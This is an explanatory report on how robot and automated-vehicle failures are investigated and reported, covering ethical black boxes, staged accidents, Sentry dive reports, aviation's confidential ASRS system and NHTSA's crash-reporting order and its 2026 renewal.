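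The investigators photograph the flat and interview Rose, Barbara, the paramedic, the manager of the complex and a cleaner, Michelle. Rose remembers nothing after the fall, and Barbara was too shocked to notice the robot. The investigators therefore look for physical evidence or data to confirm what witnesses tell them. The robot's log for the previous 24 hours shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in Rose's home, and that its navigation sensors were producing errors. Michelle says she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, as the complex required, which may explain the sensor errors.

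The investigators then use *why-because analysis*, which the computer scientist Peter Ladkin and colleagues developed. They list the relevant events, including things that should have happened but did not, and link each to its causes in a diagram. To test a link, they ask whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. The diagram shows Rose's fall, which the robot did not cause, and the robot's failure to raise the alarm as separate accidents. The table applies this test to the failure to raise the alarm.

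| Way of raising the alarm | Why it failed | If only this problem had been absent |
|---|---|---|
| The robot hears Rose call | It was too far away | Still no alarm, because the hub connection was down |
| The robot's sensors detect the fall | Disinfectant had almost certainly damaged them | Still no alarm, for the same reason |
| Rose uses her alarm bracelet | She had forgotten to put it on | Still no alarm, because the bracelet also relied on the hub |
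| Sensors around the home detect the fall | The hub connection was down | Possibly an alarm |

By this test, neither the disinfectant nor the forgotten bracelet changed the outcome that day. But if investigators dealt only with the decisive cause, the sensors would still be damaged the next time Rose fell. Winfield and colleagues therefore recommend changes to address all the weaknesses, in order of priority, with a backup connection first and a ban on disinfectant last.

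The robot had detected its lost connection and repeatedly asked for help aloud, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. Their second recommendation is that the robot alert a maintenance engineer instead.

The proposed investigation team has three independent members: an experienced investigator, an expert on human-robot interaction, and an expert on robot hardware and software. A senior manager from the accident site and a senior engineer from the manufacturer would join them. The engineer can explain the log but has an interest in the team's conclusions. The manager's presence may be a bigger problem, because the log records where people were in Rose's flat and could show Michelle's employer how long she spent on each task. She might speak less freely with a manager from the complex on the team, which would defeat the purpose of a no-blame inquiry. The independent members could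 interview her alone and consult the manager and engineer only for technical information.

### A staged accident with an exoskeleton

To try out the method, the researchers staged accidents with real robots and volunteers. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one from February 2024. In the story, a warehouse worker named Paul wears a powered exoskeleton, a frame that helps him lift heavy boxes. He argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back in the scuffle that follows. Paul ignores advice to take a break and goes back to work alone. A box then falls on his face, and he says the exoskeleton stopped him from protecting himself.

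Other volunteers played a second supervisor, a senior manager, a paramedic and a representative of the manufacturer. They had no scripts, and only the volunteer who played Paul knew the whole story beforehand. Two more volunteers acted as investigators and arrived after the accident, knowing only what type of robot it involved. They inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed all six participants and then examined the recorder's data.

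The recorder was designed to store 12 measurements every second. Six covered the arm muscle activity detected by sensors and the resulting decisions to move the elbows. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. An unplanned fault on the day prevented the recorder from capturing the muscle data.

The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement at the time of the scuffle, which suggested that he had not, but the missing muscle data left them with little confidence. The elbow data would have been weak evidence anyway, because Paul could have pushed with his shoulder or given a quick shove between two measurements.

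They were much more confident about the second accident. When Paul fell, every measurement in the log went to zero, which they took as evidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had secretly disconnected it. Winfield and colleagues call the data unambiguous, but a fault in the recorder or its wireless link might have produced similar zeros. Witness evidence helps rule that out, since in the story both Paul and the paramedic found the exoskeleton would not move.

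The investigators recommended a minimum distance between the wearer and other workers, and a rule that a manager's instruction to stop must be obeyed. They also recommended a fail-safe to keep the exoskeleton from freezing under load if it lost power, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors. The fail-safe would protect wearers whatever caused the power failure, so investigators can sometimes prevent the next injury without tracing every cause. The alarm is harder to justify from this accident, because the data could be missing due to a failure of the recorder rather than the sensors.

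The exercise shows that two people can use the method to find a planted fault within a day. It doesn't show how much the recorder helped, because no other team investigated the same accident without the log. The volunteers didn't risk losing their jobs or being sued, so the exercise couldn't test whether a promise of no blame makes witnesses more honest.

### Who would investigate a real accident

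According to Robohub, the project has also tested versions of the recorder on two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. The Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots* reports that the project's researchers presented the draft standard to experts and policymakers at a British parliamentary roundtable. None of these trials or presentations involved a manufacturer adopting the recorder for robots on sale. By contrast, event data recorders are already widespread in road vehicles and have had an engineering standard since 2004.

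Somebody must also have the authority and skill to investigate an accident. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues found no equivalent of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch for robots that work among people. If Rose had lived in an English care home, staff could have reported her accident to the health and social care regulator or the workplace safety regulator, but the researchers doubted that either had the necessary expertise. They wanted such regulators to set up robot investigation branches. Without one, Rose's family would have to rely on the manufacturer's good will to find out what went wrong.

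## Reporting and sharing failures in robotics

An accident investigation explains one event. Learning how often a robot fails, and under what conditions, also requires records of its ordinary runs, including those without failures. Developers have seldom kept such records. For *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems*, Wienke and Wrede (2017) asked developers to estimate how often their systems failed, because measured rates were rarely available. Most of the 61 people who completed the survey were university researchers. Some estimated that minutes or a few hours passed between failures, while others estimated days or weeks, and the survey could not explain the difference.

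### The dive reports of an underwater robot

One exception is Sentry, a robot submarine that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts uses for deep-sea surveys. After every dive, its operators write a report with statistics and a short account of what Sentry was meant to do, what it did and why the dive ended. *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (Thierauf and Scheutz, 2026) analyses the reports from 445 dives, which lasted about 5,400 hours in total and covered more than 12,000 kilometres.

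Two large language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, classified what had gone wrong in the accounts. They agreed on 264 of 387 classifications (68%), and the researchers settled the other 123. The researchers reviewed only the disagreements, so they could have missed a mistake that both models made.

| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No issues | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departed from the plan but completed the mission | 168 | 37.8% |
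| Aborted | 24 | 5.4% |

Sentry completed its mission on about 95% of dives, but 43% of dives departed from the plan in some way. The success rate alone does not show how often the robot or its operators had to recover from a problem. Thierauf and Scheutz counted any departure from the plan, including changes operators made because of bad weather or lack of time, so the 43% is not a malfunction rate.

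On one dive, a methane sensor attached to Sentry's recovery hook created uneven drag at speeds above 0.6 metres per second. Sentry finished the survey but strayed from its planned lines, and the operators decided not to exceed 0.6 metres per second on later surveys. The table shows the researchers' scheme for classifying failures and one way to apply it to this dive.

| Dimension | Categories | The methane sensor |
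|---|---|---|
| Cause | Hardware, software, environment or human error | Hardware |
| Condition | Constant or intermittent; before, during or after some state; caused by that state or only correlated with it | During travel above 0.6 metres per second, and caused by it |
| Effect | Abortive (the mission ends), deviative (behaviour departs from the plan) or degradative (strain or wear that does not yet affect behaviour) | Deviative |

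The condition is the most useful part for an operator. Sentry's crew could avoid the problem at once by slowing down, without redesigning anything.

Hardware failures were the most common, though no single cause accounted for a majority. Wienke and Wrede's respondents also named hardware most often. Most of Sentry's failures were intermittent, and more than one in five were constant. Thierauf and Scheutz do not give the number of failures from each cause, so a designer cannot use their results to decide how to divide a budget between, for example, sensors and software. The ranking also may not apply to a warehouse robot, because Sentry works in the deep sea, which puts extreme stress on hardware.

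Written reports are also weak evidence of causes. A sensor set to switch off after a fixed time might stop halfway through every dive and seem to fail because of the depth. Thierauf and Scheutz say that investigators usually need access to the running system to tell the difference.

The researchers intend the scheme mainly for robots' planning software, which could use it to avoid conditions that lead to failure and to explain its decisions. For example, a robot might report that it cannot do a task because the task needs a power channel that disables a sensor. An operator could act on that explanation. The researchers have left building such software to future work.

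### How much goes unreported

Published research contains far less detail about failures than Sentry's dive reports do. *Reporting Risks in AI-Based Assistive Technology Research* (Ahmadi, Lewis and Sukhai, 2024) reviewed papers on AI systems for people with visual impairments, such as aids that describe images or help with navigation. The review covered a random sample of 100 from 648 papers published between 2017 and 2022.

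| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Acknowledged that the system could fail | 74% |
| Explained when or how it would fail | 32% |
| Gave an example of a failure | 22% |
| Discussed the consequences of failure | 2% |

The 74% comes from a generous count, which includes papers that reported only an accuracy figure. A blind pedestrian could not learn from such a figure whether an aid's errors occur mostly in fog.

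The other 78% of papers gave no example of a failure. Some had little to report, since 15 of the 100 papers did not demonstrate a working system. But even if all 22 papers with examples came from the remaining 85, 74% of those 85 gave no example.

Papers that tested the system with people were more likely to describe failures. Of these 27 papers, 12 (44%) gave an example, compared with 10 of the other 73 (14%). Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that failures are more likely to go unnoticed without such a test. This is plausible, because users do things that designers don't expect, but researchers who recruit users may also be more careful about reporting failures.

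The sample includes aids that are not robots and stops in 2022, so these figures do not show how often robotics papers describe failures today. Two more recent proposals for better reporting in robotics identify the same omission as a problem, but neither measures how often it occurs.

### Four ways of reporting failures

The first of these proposals is for robots that learn a task from human demonstrations. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, complain that most papers on such robots give a success rate and little else. They want researchers to publish the kinds of failure they saw and how often each occurred, along with a written description and images or video. During each run, an evaluator would answer questions on a form, such as whether the robot picked up the object or collided with anything.

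In one of their examples, two programs controlled a robot that had to put an energy bar on a tray.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Usual failure | Did not grasp the bar, or dropped it too early (6 of 7 failures) | Picked up the bar but moved away from the tray or put the bar elsewhere (all 6 failures) |

The success rates of A and B are too similar to show which program is better, but the programs fail in different ways, so they require different precautions. Someone working with A should watch the robot's grip, and someone working with B should check where the robot leaves the bar.

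A failure rate also depends on the surroundings. Another program folded shirts successfully in 13 of 20 runs. After the researchers reorganised their laboratory, the program failed all eight runs from the same starting positions. If its true success rate had still been 65% and the runs were independent, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been less than one in 4,000. A published rate is therefore of little use to a buyer without a description of the test conditions.

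A form can miss failures that nobody thought to ask about. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers also write *vignettes*, short first-person accounts of what they saw and felt when an interaction went wrong. In one of its six examples, a conference visitor asked a robot for information and leaned in to read its screen. The robot gestured as it spoke, hit the visitor and carried on talking. In another, a supermarket robot recommended a wine but could not tell the customer where to find it, so the customer chose a different one. A form that recorded only whether each robot had answered the question might have counted both interactions as successes.

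Vignettes can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Their writers also choose what to include and may need other people's consent. Axelsson and colleagues, for example, asked the designers of two of the robots for permission to use them as examples. The most embarrassing failures may never be reported if designers can refuse.

Workshops let researchers discuss failures more privately. In 2025, one workshop dealt with robots in extreme environments and another with robots in public and private spaces. *Failing Forward* (Tian, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a half-day workshop on both subjects, planned for a conference in Edinburgh in March 2026. The organisers restricted it to in-person attendance so that participants would speak candidly, and invited each participant to write a short paper about a deployment. They would publish the papers only with the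 participants' consent. They also planned to produce checklists and an open classification of failures, covering every stage from study design to publication.

Participants in the 2025 workshops reported that small oversights in planning or communication could cause major breakdowns, and that people were often a bigger factor than the robot. These observations are useful for planning a deployment, but they are participants' impressions rather than a count of failures.

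Engineers in fields such as aerospace and medical devices use a stricter procedure called a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. According to *Failure Reporting*, an explainer from the engineers' professional body IEEE, each report identifies the failed part, when it failed, the symptoms, the conditions and who observed the failure. Engineers then look for the cause, change the design, process or procedure, and check whether the change worked. A database links each failure to its analysis and correction.

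| Practice | What people record | Who records it | Who can use it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller robot-learning papers | Types of failure, frequencies, conditions and video | The evaluator who runs the tests | Researchers and developers choosing a system | Extra work during each test |
| Vignettes | One interaction in detail, including surprises and feelings | Researchers and developers who saw it | Researchers in several fields | Time to write and revise, and space in the paper |
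| Workshops | Stories of deployments and lessons from them | Researchers and practitioners | People in the room, and readers if the speaker agrees | Travel and preparation |
| FRACAS | Part, time, symptoms, conditions, cause and correction | Staff who observe the failure, then engineers | The organisation, its customers and regulators | Staff time and a maintained database |

These practices can complement one another. After reading a vignette about a robot hitting a visitor, researchers could add a question about gestures to their form and use the responses to learn how often such incidents happen. But only FRACAS requires somebody to correct the fault and check the result. A company that used it properly would compare failure rates before and after a correction. The public evidence on Waymo's school bus recall lacks this comparison.

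A company's FRACAS records can help an operator only if the company shares them. Engineers in the oil and gas industry developed ISO 14224, a standard for describing failures consistently, so that facilities can combine their data. Robotics researchers would need a similar standard before they could compare Sentry's "deviative" failures with those of a delivery robot.

None of these proposals for robotics includes a test of its effect on trust. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest that users told about the energy-bar failures might prefer one program to the other, but they did not ask any users. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that missing information can lead people to trust an aid too much or too little, but they did not measure this either. A simple experiment could tell some participants only the success rates of the two energy-bar programs, and tell others how each program usually failed as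 well. If the second group checked the grip with program A and the final position with program B, the fuller report would have improved their reliance.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

American aviation extends much of the no-blame principle to people who report their own mistakes. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected their accounts since 1976. It was created after an airliner crashed into a mountain. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, NTSB investigators learned that a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same air traffic control instruction six weeks earlier and had barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own crews, but other airlines did not hear about the near miss.

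The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, tried to collect reports itself in 1975. After six months it had received none, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union said the FAA could not be the one to receive reports, presumably because it could also punish pilots. The union suggested NASA, which had no such power. According to NASA, it receives and analyses the reports as an independent third party, while the FAA provides funding and protects the people who report.

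Anyone involved in aviation operations can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The *ASRS Program Briefing* lists pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers, mechanics, ground staff and drone crews. They sent 106,087 reports in 2023.

FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* describes two protections, confidentiality and limited immunity from FAA enforcement. A pilot who broke a rule gets the immunity only if she meets four conditions, which NASA (2016) sets out:

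- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The violation did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found her to have violated aviation rules in the previous five years.
- She sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who accidentally descends too early and reports it the next day can therefore qualify, unless the descent ends in a crash. These conditions make the system best suited to near misses, which airlines can learn from before anyone gets hurt.

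A safety analyst removes anything that could identify the person and keeps the details of the incident. NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, explains that analysts send alerts about serious hazards to organisations with the authority to correct them. Others can read the newsletter or search NASA's *ASRS Database Online*. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that it had never breached a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports. She also credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight.

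The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. NASA received about 400 a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023 because more people flew and more of them knew about the system and were willing to use it, not because flying became 22 times as dangerous. NASA's reports can reveal a hazard but not how often it occurs, because nobody files reports for uneventful flights. Sentry's operators write up every dive, so their records can show both a hazard and its frequency.

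The early history of the system also provides some evidence about trust, because pilots who report their own mistakes risk their careers and depend on the recipient to protect them. Pilots sent no reports to the FAA's programme but hundreds a month to NASA's. This doesn't prove that the change of recipient was responsible, because the FAA's deputy administrator had also insisted on strong immunity. The evidence also concerns the trust of people who report failures, and does not show whether passengers trusted airlines more as a result.

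### Copying the system for robots

NASA has considered applying the model to other domains and discusses this in part of a presentation (NASA, 2021). A version for robots is worth trying, but it would need several changes.

A warehouse worker's employer would have to promise not to punish her for reporting a robot's failure, perhaps in an agreement with a union. The FAA can make that promise to a pilot because it issues her licence, but a warehouse worker has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear her employer. Airlines offer a precedent with their own programmes, in which staff report to the company. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* explains that pilots who do so receive limited immunity from disciplinary action. The FAA counts 262 operators with such programmes, and a labour organisation is usually a partner.

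If a company's reporting programme warned only its own staff, other companies could remain unaware of the failures. Airlines have partly solved this problem, since ASRS processes reports from their programmes, according to NASA's presentation. Hospitals or warehouse companies could likewise send their reports to a university or public agency that had no power to punish anyone.

Confidentiality would also be harder to protect. If a hospital has only two delivery robots, its managers may recognise a nurse from her description of what happened. The analyst would have to remove her name, the ward and the date, but keep the robot's model and software version, because other hospitals need those to know whether they face the same problem. Manufacturers might object, since the model and version identify their product.

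Some near misses would go unreported because nobody noticed them. A nurse who receives the right medicine has no reason to suspect that the robot almost went to the wrong room, whereas a pilot who descends too low may get a warning. An ethical black box could help investigators find unnoticed near misses if it recorded the robot's decisions.

Lastly, someone would have to act on the alerts. Without the robot investigation branches that Winfield and colleagues proposed, the manufacturer might be the only obvious recipient. Because reporting would be voluntary, the reports also could not replace the crash reports that vehicle companies are required to file.

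### Who decides what counts as a failure

Better reporting will not help everyone if the people who design the forms leave out problems that matter to others. Muravyov and Cila's *Designing with Fallibility* (2026) examines this problem using feminist technoscience, which studies how researchers' social positions affect what they accept as knowledge. It argues that research on robot failures usually lets designers define the failure and treats users mainly as a source of data.

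In the energy-bar test, for example, Kress-Gazit and colleagues counted a run as successful if the bar ended up on the tray and the tray was on the table. They did not count collisions with other objects as failures. This is reasonable for comparing two programs in a laboratory, but someone whose coffee the robot had knocked over is unlikely to call the run a success. Even experts can disagree about a simple case. When three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip over the empty cup, two called it a failure and one called it a success.

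Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designs a robot's behaviour write the definition of success, and that a different person judge the runs. Using a separate judge helps expose a vague definition, but the definition still reflects the designer's priorities, so operators and bystanders should help write it too. Researchers could then keep it fixed during the test so that the results remain comparable.

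Muravyov and Cila also ask who does the work when a robot fails. They cite studies of care homes in which staff reset malfunctioning robots, explained what had happened and calmed distressed residents. A record showing only that the robot completed its task omits this work. Five minutes spent on each of the 1,605 requests for help from Tolmeijer and colleagues' care-home robot would have added up to about 134 hours. A good failure report should therefore include who solved the problem, how long it took and what that person had to put off.

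Researchers have proposed that robots watch people's facial expressions to detect failures. Muravyov and Cila warn that this could amount to surveillance, especially in a workplace. A care worker, for example, might have to accept a camera pointed at her face so that the manufacturer could improve its product.

Their most important objection is to the assumption that every failure is a reason to improve the robot. Some failures may show that a robot is unsuitable for a place or a task. When the company Starship put delivery robots on American university campuses, some students started a petition against them and others used them in pranks. Designers responded mainly with lights, polite voice messages and signals showing what the robot was about to do. These may have prevented some misunderstandings, but they did not address whether the students wanted to share their paths with robots at all.

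Muravyov and Cila selected papers to support a theoretical argument and did not count how often researchers make these assumptions, so their review cannot show how widespread the problem is. But they are right that constantly increasing trust is desirable only if robots are always good, and that a failure may show that a user's mistrust is justified. An organisation that collects failure reports should therefore be prepared either to repair a robot or to withdraw it, and should consult the staff who have dealt with its failures before deciding.

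## Crash reporting and investigation rules for automated vehicles

Companies that make or run automated vehicles in the United States must report serious crashes, whereas pilots can choose whether to tell NASA about a near miss. NHTSA, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has required these crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order 2021-01. A company must report what it knows about a crash, but it does not have to find out why the crash happened.

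### Which crashes companies must report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to companies that NHTSA has named and served with the order, so private owners don't have to report anything. The companies include carmakers, suppliers of driving software and fleet companies. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) puts their number at 106.

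The order covers crashes on public roads in which an ADS or Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if it did not engage. Suppose a Level 2 system stops detecting the lane markings and switches itself off while the driver is reading a message. Eight seconds later, the car hits a barrier and the airbag deploys. The system was off at impact, but the manufacturer must still report the crash because the handover may have contributed to it. The 30-second window also includes some crashes unrelated to automation, such as when a driver switches the system off to leave a motorway and hits another car at the junction 25 seconds later.

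A *crash* is a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated vehicle does not have to touch anything. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and a van swerves around it into a parked car, the robotaxi company may have to report the crash. The order did not require Waymo to report its cars' violations in passing stopped school buses, because the cars passed without any impact.

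The deadlines depend on the result of the crash and the type of system. They run from the day the company learns of the crash.

| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody dies or goes to hospital for treatment | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 5 days | 5 days |
| A tow truck takes any vehicle away | 5 days | No report |
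| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

Before June 2025, companies had one day to report a crash that involved a death, hospital treatment or a vulnerable road user. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) gives two reasons for extending the deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays even though the agency often took several days to follow up, and most companies contacted NHTSA directly after a noteworthy crash anyway. It makes sense not to require a weekend report that nobody will read for days. Relying on voluntary contact is riskier,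 as Cruise's incomplete reports about its San Francisco crash showed.

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. If the company later receives new information, it must update certain parts of the report by the middle of the following month, but it does not have to seek that information out, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page, where the agency publishes the data.

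### What companies can keep confidential

NHTSA removes personal information from the reports and publishes the rest every month. Companies can claim business confidentiality for only three items:

- the name or version of the automation system
- whether the vehicle was within its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its makers designed it to drive
- the narrative, a written description of what happened before, during and after the crash

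The narrative is the greatest loss, because readers would expect it to include details that the standard fields might leave out. If a taxi hit a pedestrian and then dragged her along the road, those fields might show only that it hit her and that she was badly hurt.

Tesla used this right widely in 2025 to withhold the narratives of crashes involving its new robotaxis in Austin. Waymo's narratives were readable in the same files. Someone comparing the two companies could see what a Tesla had hit and how serious the alleged injuries were, but not the car's intended maneuver.

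A redaction shows only that the company has claimed that the information is confidential, not that NHTSA agrees, according to the agency's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the older data files. NHTSA keeps the information confidential until its chief counsel rules on the claim. It asks companies to claim confidentiality only for the specific information that the law protects. A company that followed this advice might redact a sentence about how its software ranks obstacles, but it would have little reason to redact the fact that its car reversed into a pole.

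### The 2026 renewal

A US agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, before it can require companies to fill in a form like this one. OMB had last approved the crash reports on 6 March 2023, for three years. On 4 March 2026, two days before that approval was due to end, NHTSA published a notice seeking an "extension" of a "currently approved" collection. On 26 May, NHTSA requested a "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" collection in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

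NHTSA did not explain the change of wording. Judging by the dates, the most likely reason is that the approval had lapsed, since its three years ended in the first week of the 60-day public comment period on the March notice. But NHTSA still described its request to OMB as an extension of a current approval, although it also called the request a reinstatement in the same document.

A lapse could matter in court because the May notice states that nobody has to answer a federal request for information unless it has a valid OMB number. A company penalised for failing to report a crash in April 2026 might use this as a defence, and NHTSA might reply that its power to demand reports comes from a separate safety law. Companies seem to have kept reporting, because NHTSA published data on reports up to 15 May.

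NHTSA received 14 comments, four of them from one person. Most commenters supported renewal but wanted changes, and NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. OMB decides whether to approve the renewal, and NHTSA's documents show only that the agency requested another three years. The order itself expires three years after it was issued on 24 April 2025. NHTSA also plans to replace it with a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to comment.

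### Consumer Reports and crashes that companies don't hear about

Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, supported renewal. It accepted that companies may need to protect some technical details but argued that they should rarely, if ever, be allowed to withhold details of a crash on a public road. Its more serious objection was that the duty to report begins only when a company receives notice of the crash.

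Ford was slow to learn of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, its Level 2 system. It already collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not designed the programme to transmit crash data. It learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash when NTSB investigators contacted it a month after that crash. If Ford then reported each crash within five days, it would have met the deadline, even though NHTSA would have heard about the Philadelphia crash some five weeks after it happened.

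Consumer Reports wants manufacturers with the technology to monitor their vehicles to be required to identify crashes. NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already covers information from any source, including news reports and lawsuits. That doesn't address the concern, because even a broad definition can't cover information a company never receives. Under the current rule, a manufacturer can reduce the number of crashes it has to report by collecting less data.

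A sensible compromise would require automatic crash notices from new vehicles that already send data to their makers. Older cars without a data connection could remain under the present rule. This change would need technical standards and time for manufacturers to comply, so it fits better in the planned regulation than in a renewal of the existing order.

Consumer Reports also cited its January 2026 survey of 2,228 American adults, in which 89% said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents involving self-driving vehicles to regulators. The figure does not show whether people want the narratives published or the rule extended to Level 2 cars.

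### The industry's case against the order

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, opposed keeping the order in its present form. It wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems, shorten the 30-second window to five seconds and stop collecting reports of minor damage. It also said the data are of limited use because they don't include the number of vehicles or the distance they travel.

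Its best argument is that a rule affecting most new cars should go through the usual rulemaking process, in which the agency publishes a proposal and answers objections, rather than rest on an order the agency issues on its own. Level 2 steering assistance was available in roughly half of new vehicles for the 2025 model year, and the share is growing. NHTSA has largely conceded the point by planning to write a regulation.

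The argument about cost is weaker. NHTSA estimates that companies will spend two hours on each report and 19,208 hours a year overall, at a labour cost of about $2.4 million. The Alliance replies that its members must also examine many crashes that turn out not to be reportable. It cites the roughly 18,000 claims and notices of injury, death and property damage that manufacturers submitted in an average year from 2018 to 2022 under an older reporting system. If each of those took an hour to check, the yearly total would rise to about 37,000 hours and $4.7 million. Spread over the 15.7 million vehicles sold for the 2025 model year, that is 30 cents per vehicle, and even ten times as much would be worth paying to find a dangerous defect early.

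Dropping Level 2 would also leave a gap in NHTSA's data. The Alliance says NHTSA could rely on the older system and on complaints from owners. But NHTSA points out that reports under the older system don't identify vehicles with Level 2 or ADS, arrive only once a quarter, and depend on somebody alleging a defect. A driver who doesn't know why her car failed to brake may never allege one.

The Alliance based its request for a five-second window on UN Regulation 171, which it describes as the European Union's approach. That regulation covers Level 2 driver assistance and requires a manufacturer to notify the authority that approves its vehicles, as soon as practical, of any safety-critical occurrence it becomes aware of. The regulation undermines the Alliance's main request because Europe applies the shorter window to the same systems that the Alliance wants to exempt.

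NHTSA kept the 30-second window to allow for the handover between car and driver, and for drivers who are confused about which of them is in control. A five-second window would exclude the crash of the driver who hit the barrier eight seconds after her system switched off. The agency has asked for research on the best length, which seems right, because nobody in this exchange offered evidence of how many relevant crashes happen between five and 30 seconds after a system switches off.

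### What the state administrators feared losing

AAMVA represents state and provincial licensing agencies in the United States and Canada. Its *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) supported renewal but warned that NHTSA had stopped collecting some useful reports of minor crashes. Many small failures of the same kind can reveal a defect before anybody gets hurt.

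The order requires a monthly report if the damage exceeds $1,000 or if the automated vehicle hits something or crashes alone. AAMVA misread it as requiring both conditions. AAMVA also welcomed the five-day rule for towed vehicles as an addition, although NHTSA describes that deadline as unchanged.

Its main concern is still valid despite these mistakes. Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind bumps it, causing $800 of damage. No report is required, because another vehicle hit the robotaxi. Fifty such crashes in a month would be strong evidence of phantom braking, but NHTSA might not receive any reports of them. The agency says the exemption filters out many cases in which another driver hit a stationary automated vehicle. It could have kept sudden stops in the data by exempting only vehicles that had been standing still for several seconds.

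AAMVA also asked for a field showing whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain. NHTSA answered that the form already has one. But companies can claim that the answer is confidential, and NHTSA says federal law prevents it from sharing confidential information with anyone else, including state governments. AAMVA's members may therefore be unable to see the answer. A state agency deciding whether to let robotaxis drive in heavy rain may have to ask the company directly.

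### What the published data can and cannot show

NHTSA's published file for 16 June 2025 to 15 May 2026 covers nearly the first 11 months under the amended order. It identifies the company that reported a crash, the vehicle's make and model, the month, the type of road and what the vehicle hit. The file is useful for finding patterns, such as repeated collisions with parked cars, but not for determining which company's vehicles are safest.

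Two hypothetical robotaxi companies each report 40 crashes in a year. Company A's cars drove 3 million miles and Company B's drove 30 million. The table lists two more facts about each company.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 40 |
| Miles | 3 million | 30 million |
| Reports per million miles | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| Crashes that sent somebody to hospital | 1 | 20 |
| Hospital crashes per million miles | 0.33 | 0.67 |
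| Hospital crashes in which the robotaxi had been waiting at a red light and another car hit it | 0 | 18 |
| Other hospital crashes per million miles | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The two companies look equally safe by number of reports. Adjusting for mileage makes B look ten times safer than A, but counting only serious crashes makes it look twice as dangerous. The narratives change the comparison again, because other drivers ran into B's stationary cars in nearly all of its serious crashes. A reader who lacked any one of these facts could reach the wrong conclusion. Even with all of them, the comparison of serious crashes would be unreliable, because A has had only one and might have been lucky or unlucky.

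NHTSA does not collect total mileage under the order. The older files have a "mileage" column, which NHTSA defines as the odometer reading of the vehicle that crashed. A crash rate calculated from the sum of that column would be meaningless, because the sum is not the distance driven by the whole fleet.

NHTSA says it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That fairly describes the agency's own needs, but other people will still use the data to compare companies. ADS fleets, at least, could report their mileage with little extra work. NHTSA expects about 67 companies to report ADS crashes. If each spent an hour a month reporting its total mileage, this would add 804 hours a year, or about 4% of the present estimate. Miles driven with Level 2 engaged are harder to count, because private owners drive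 most of those cars and some manufacturers receive little data from them.

Comparing ADS with Level 2 is even less reliable. NHTSA expects reports of about 5,425 ADS crashes a year and 3,704 Level 2 crashes, although millions of vehicles have Level 2 and far fewer have an ADS. Companies must report even a scraped bumper if an ADS was driving, so the higher figure doesn't show that an ADS is more dangerous. Comparing only five-day reports reduces the ADS figure to 2,810, but that still includes crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing.

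Differences in how many crashes companies learn about can also distort comparisons between Level 2 systems. Suppose two carmakers' systems are each involved in 200 reportable crashes. One carmaker learns of 190 because its cars send an automatic signal, while the other relies on complaints and lawsuits and learns of 60. The second carmaker's cars will look about three times as safe in the data only because it learned of fewer crashes. NHTSA warns readers about this problem, but no one can correct for it without knowing how many crashes each company missed.

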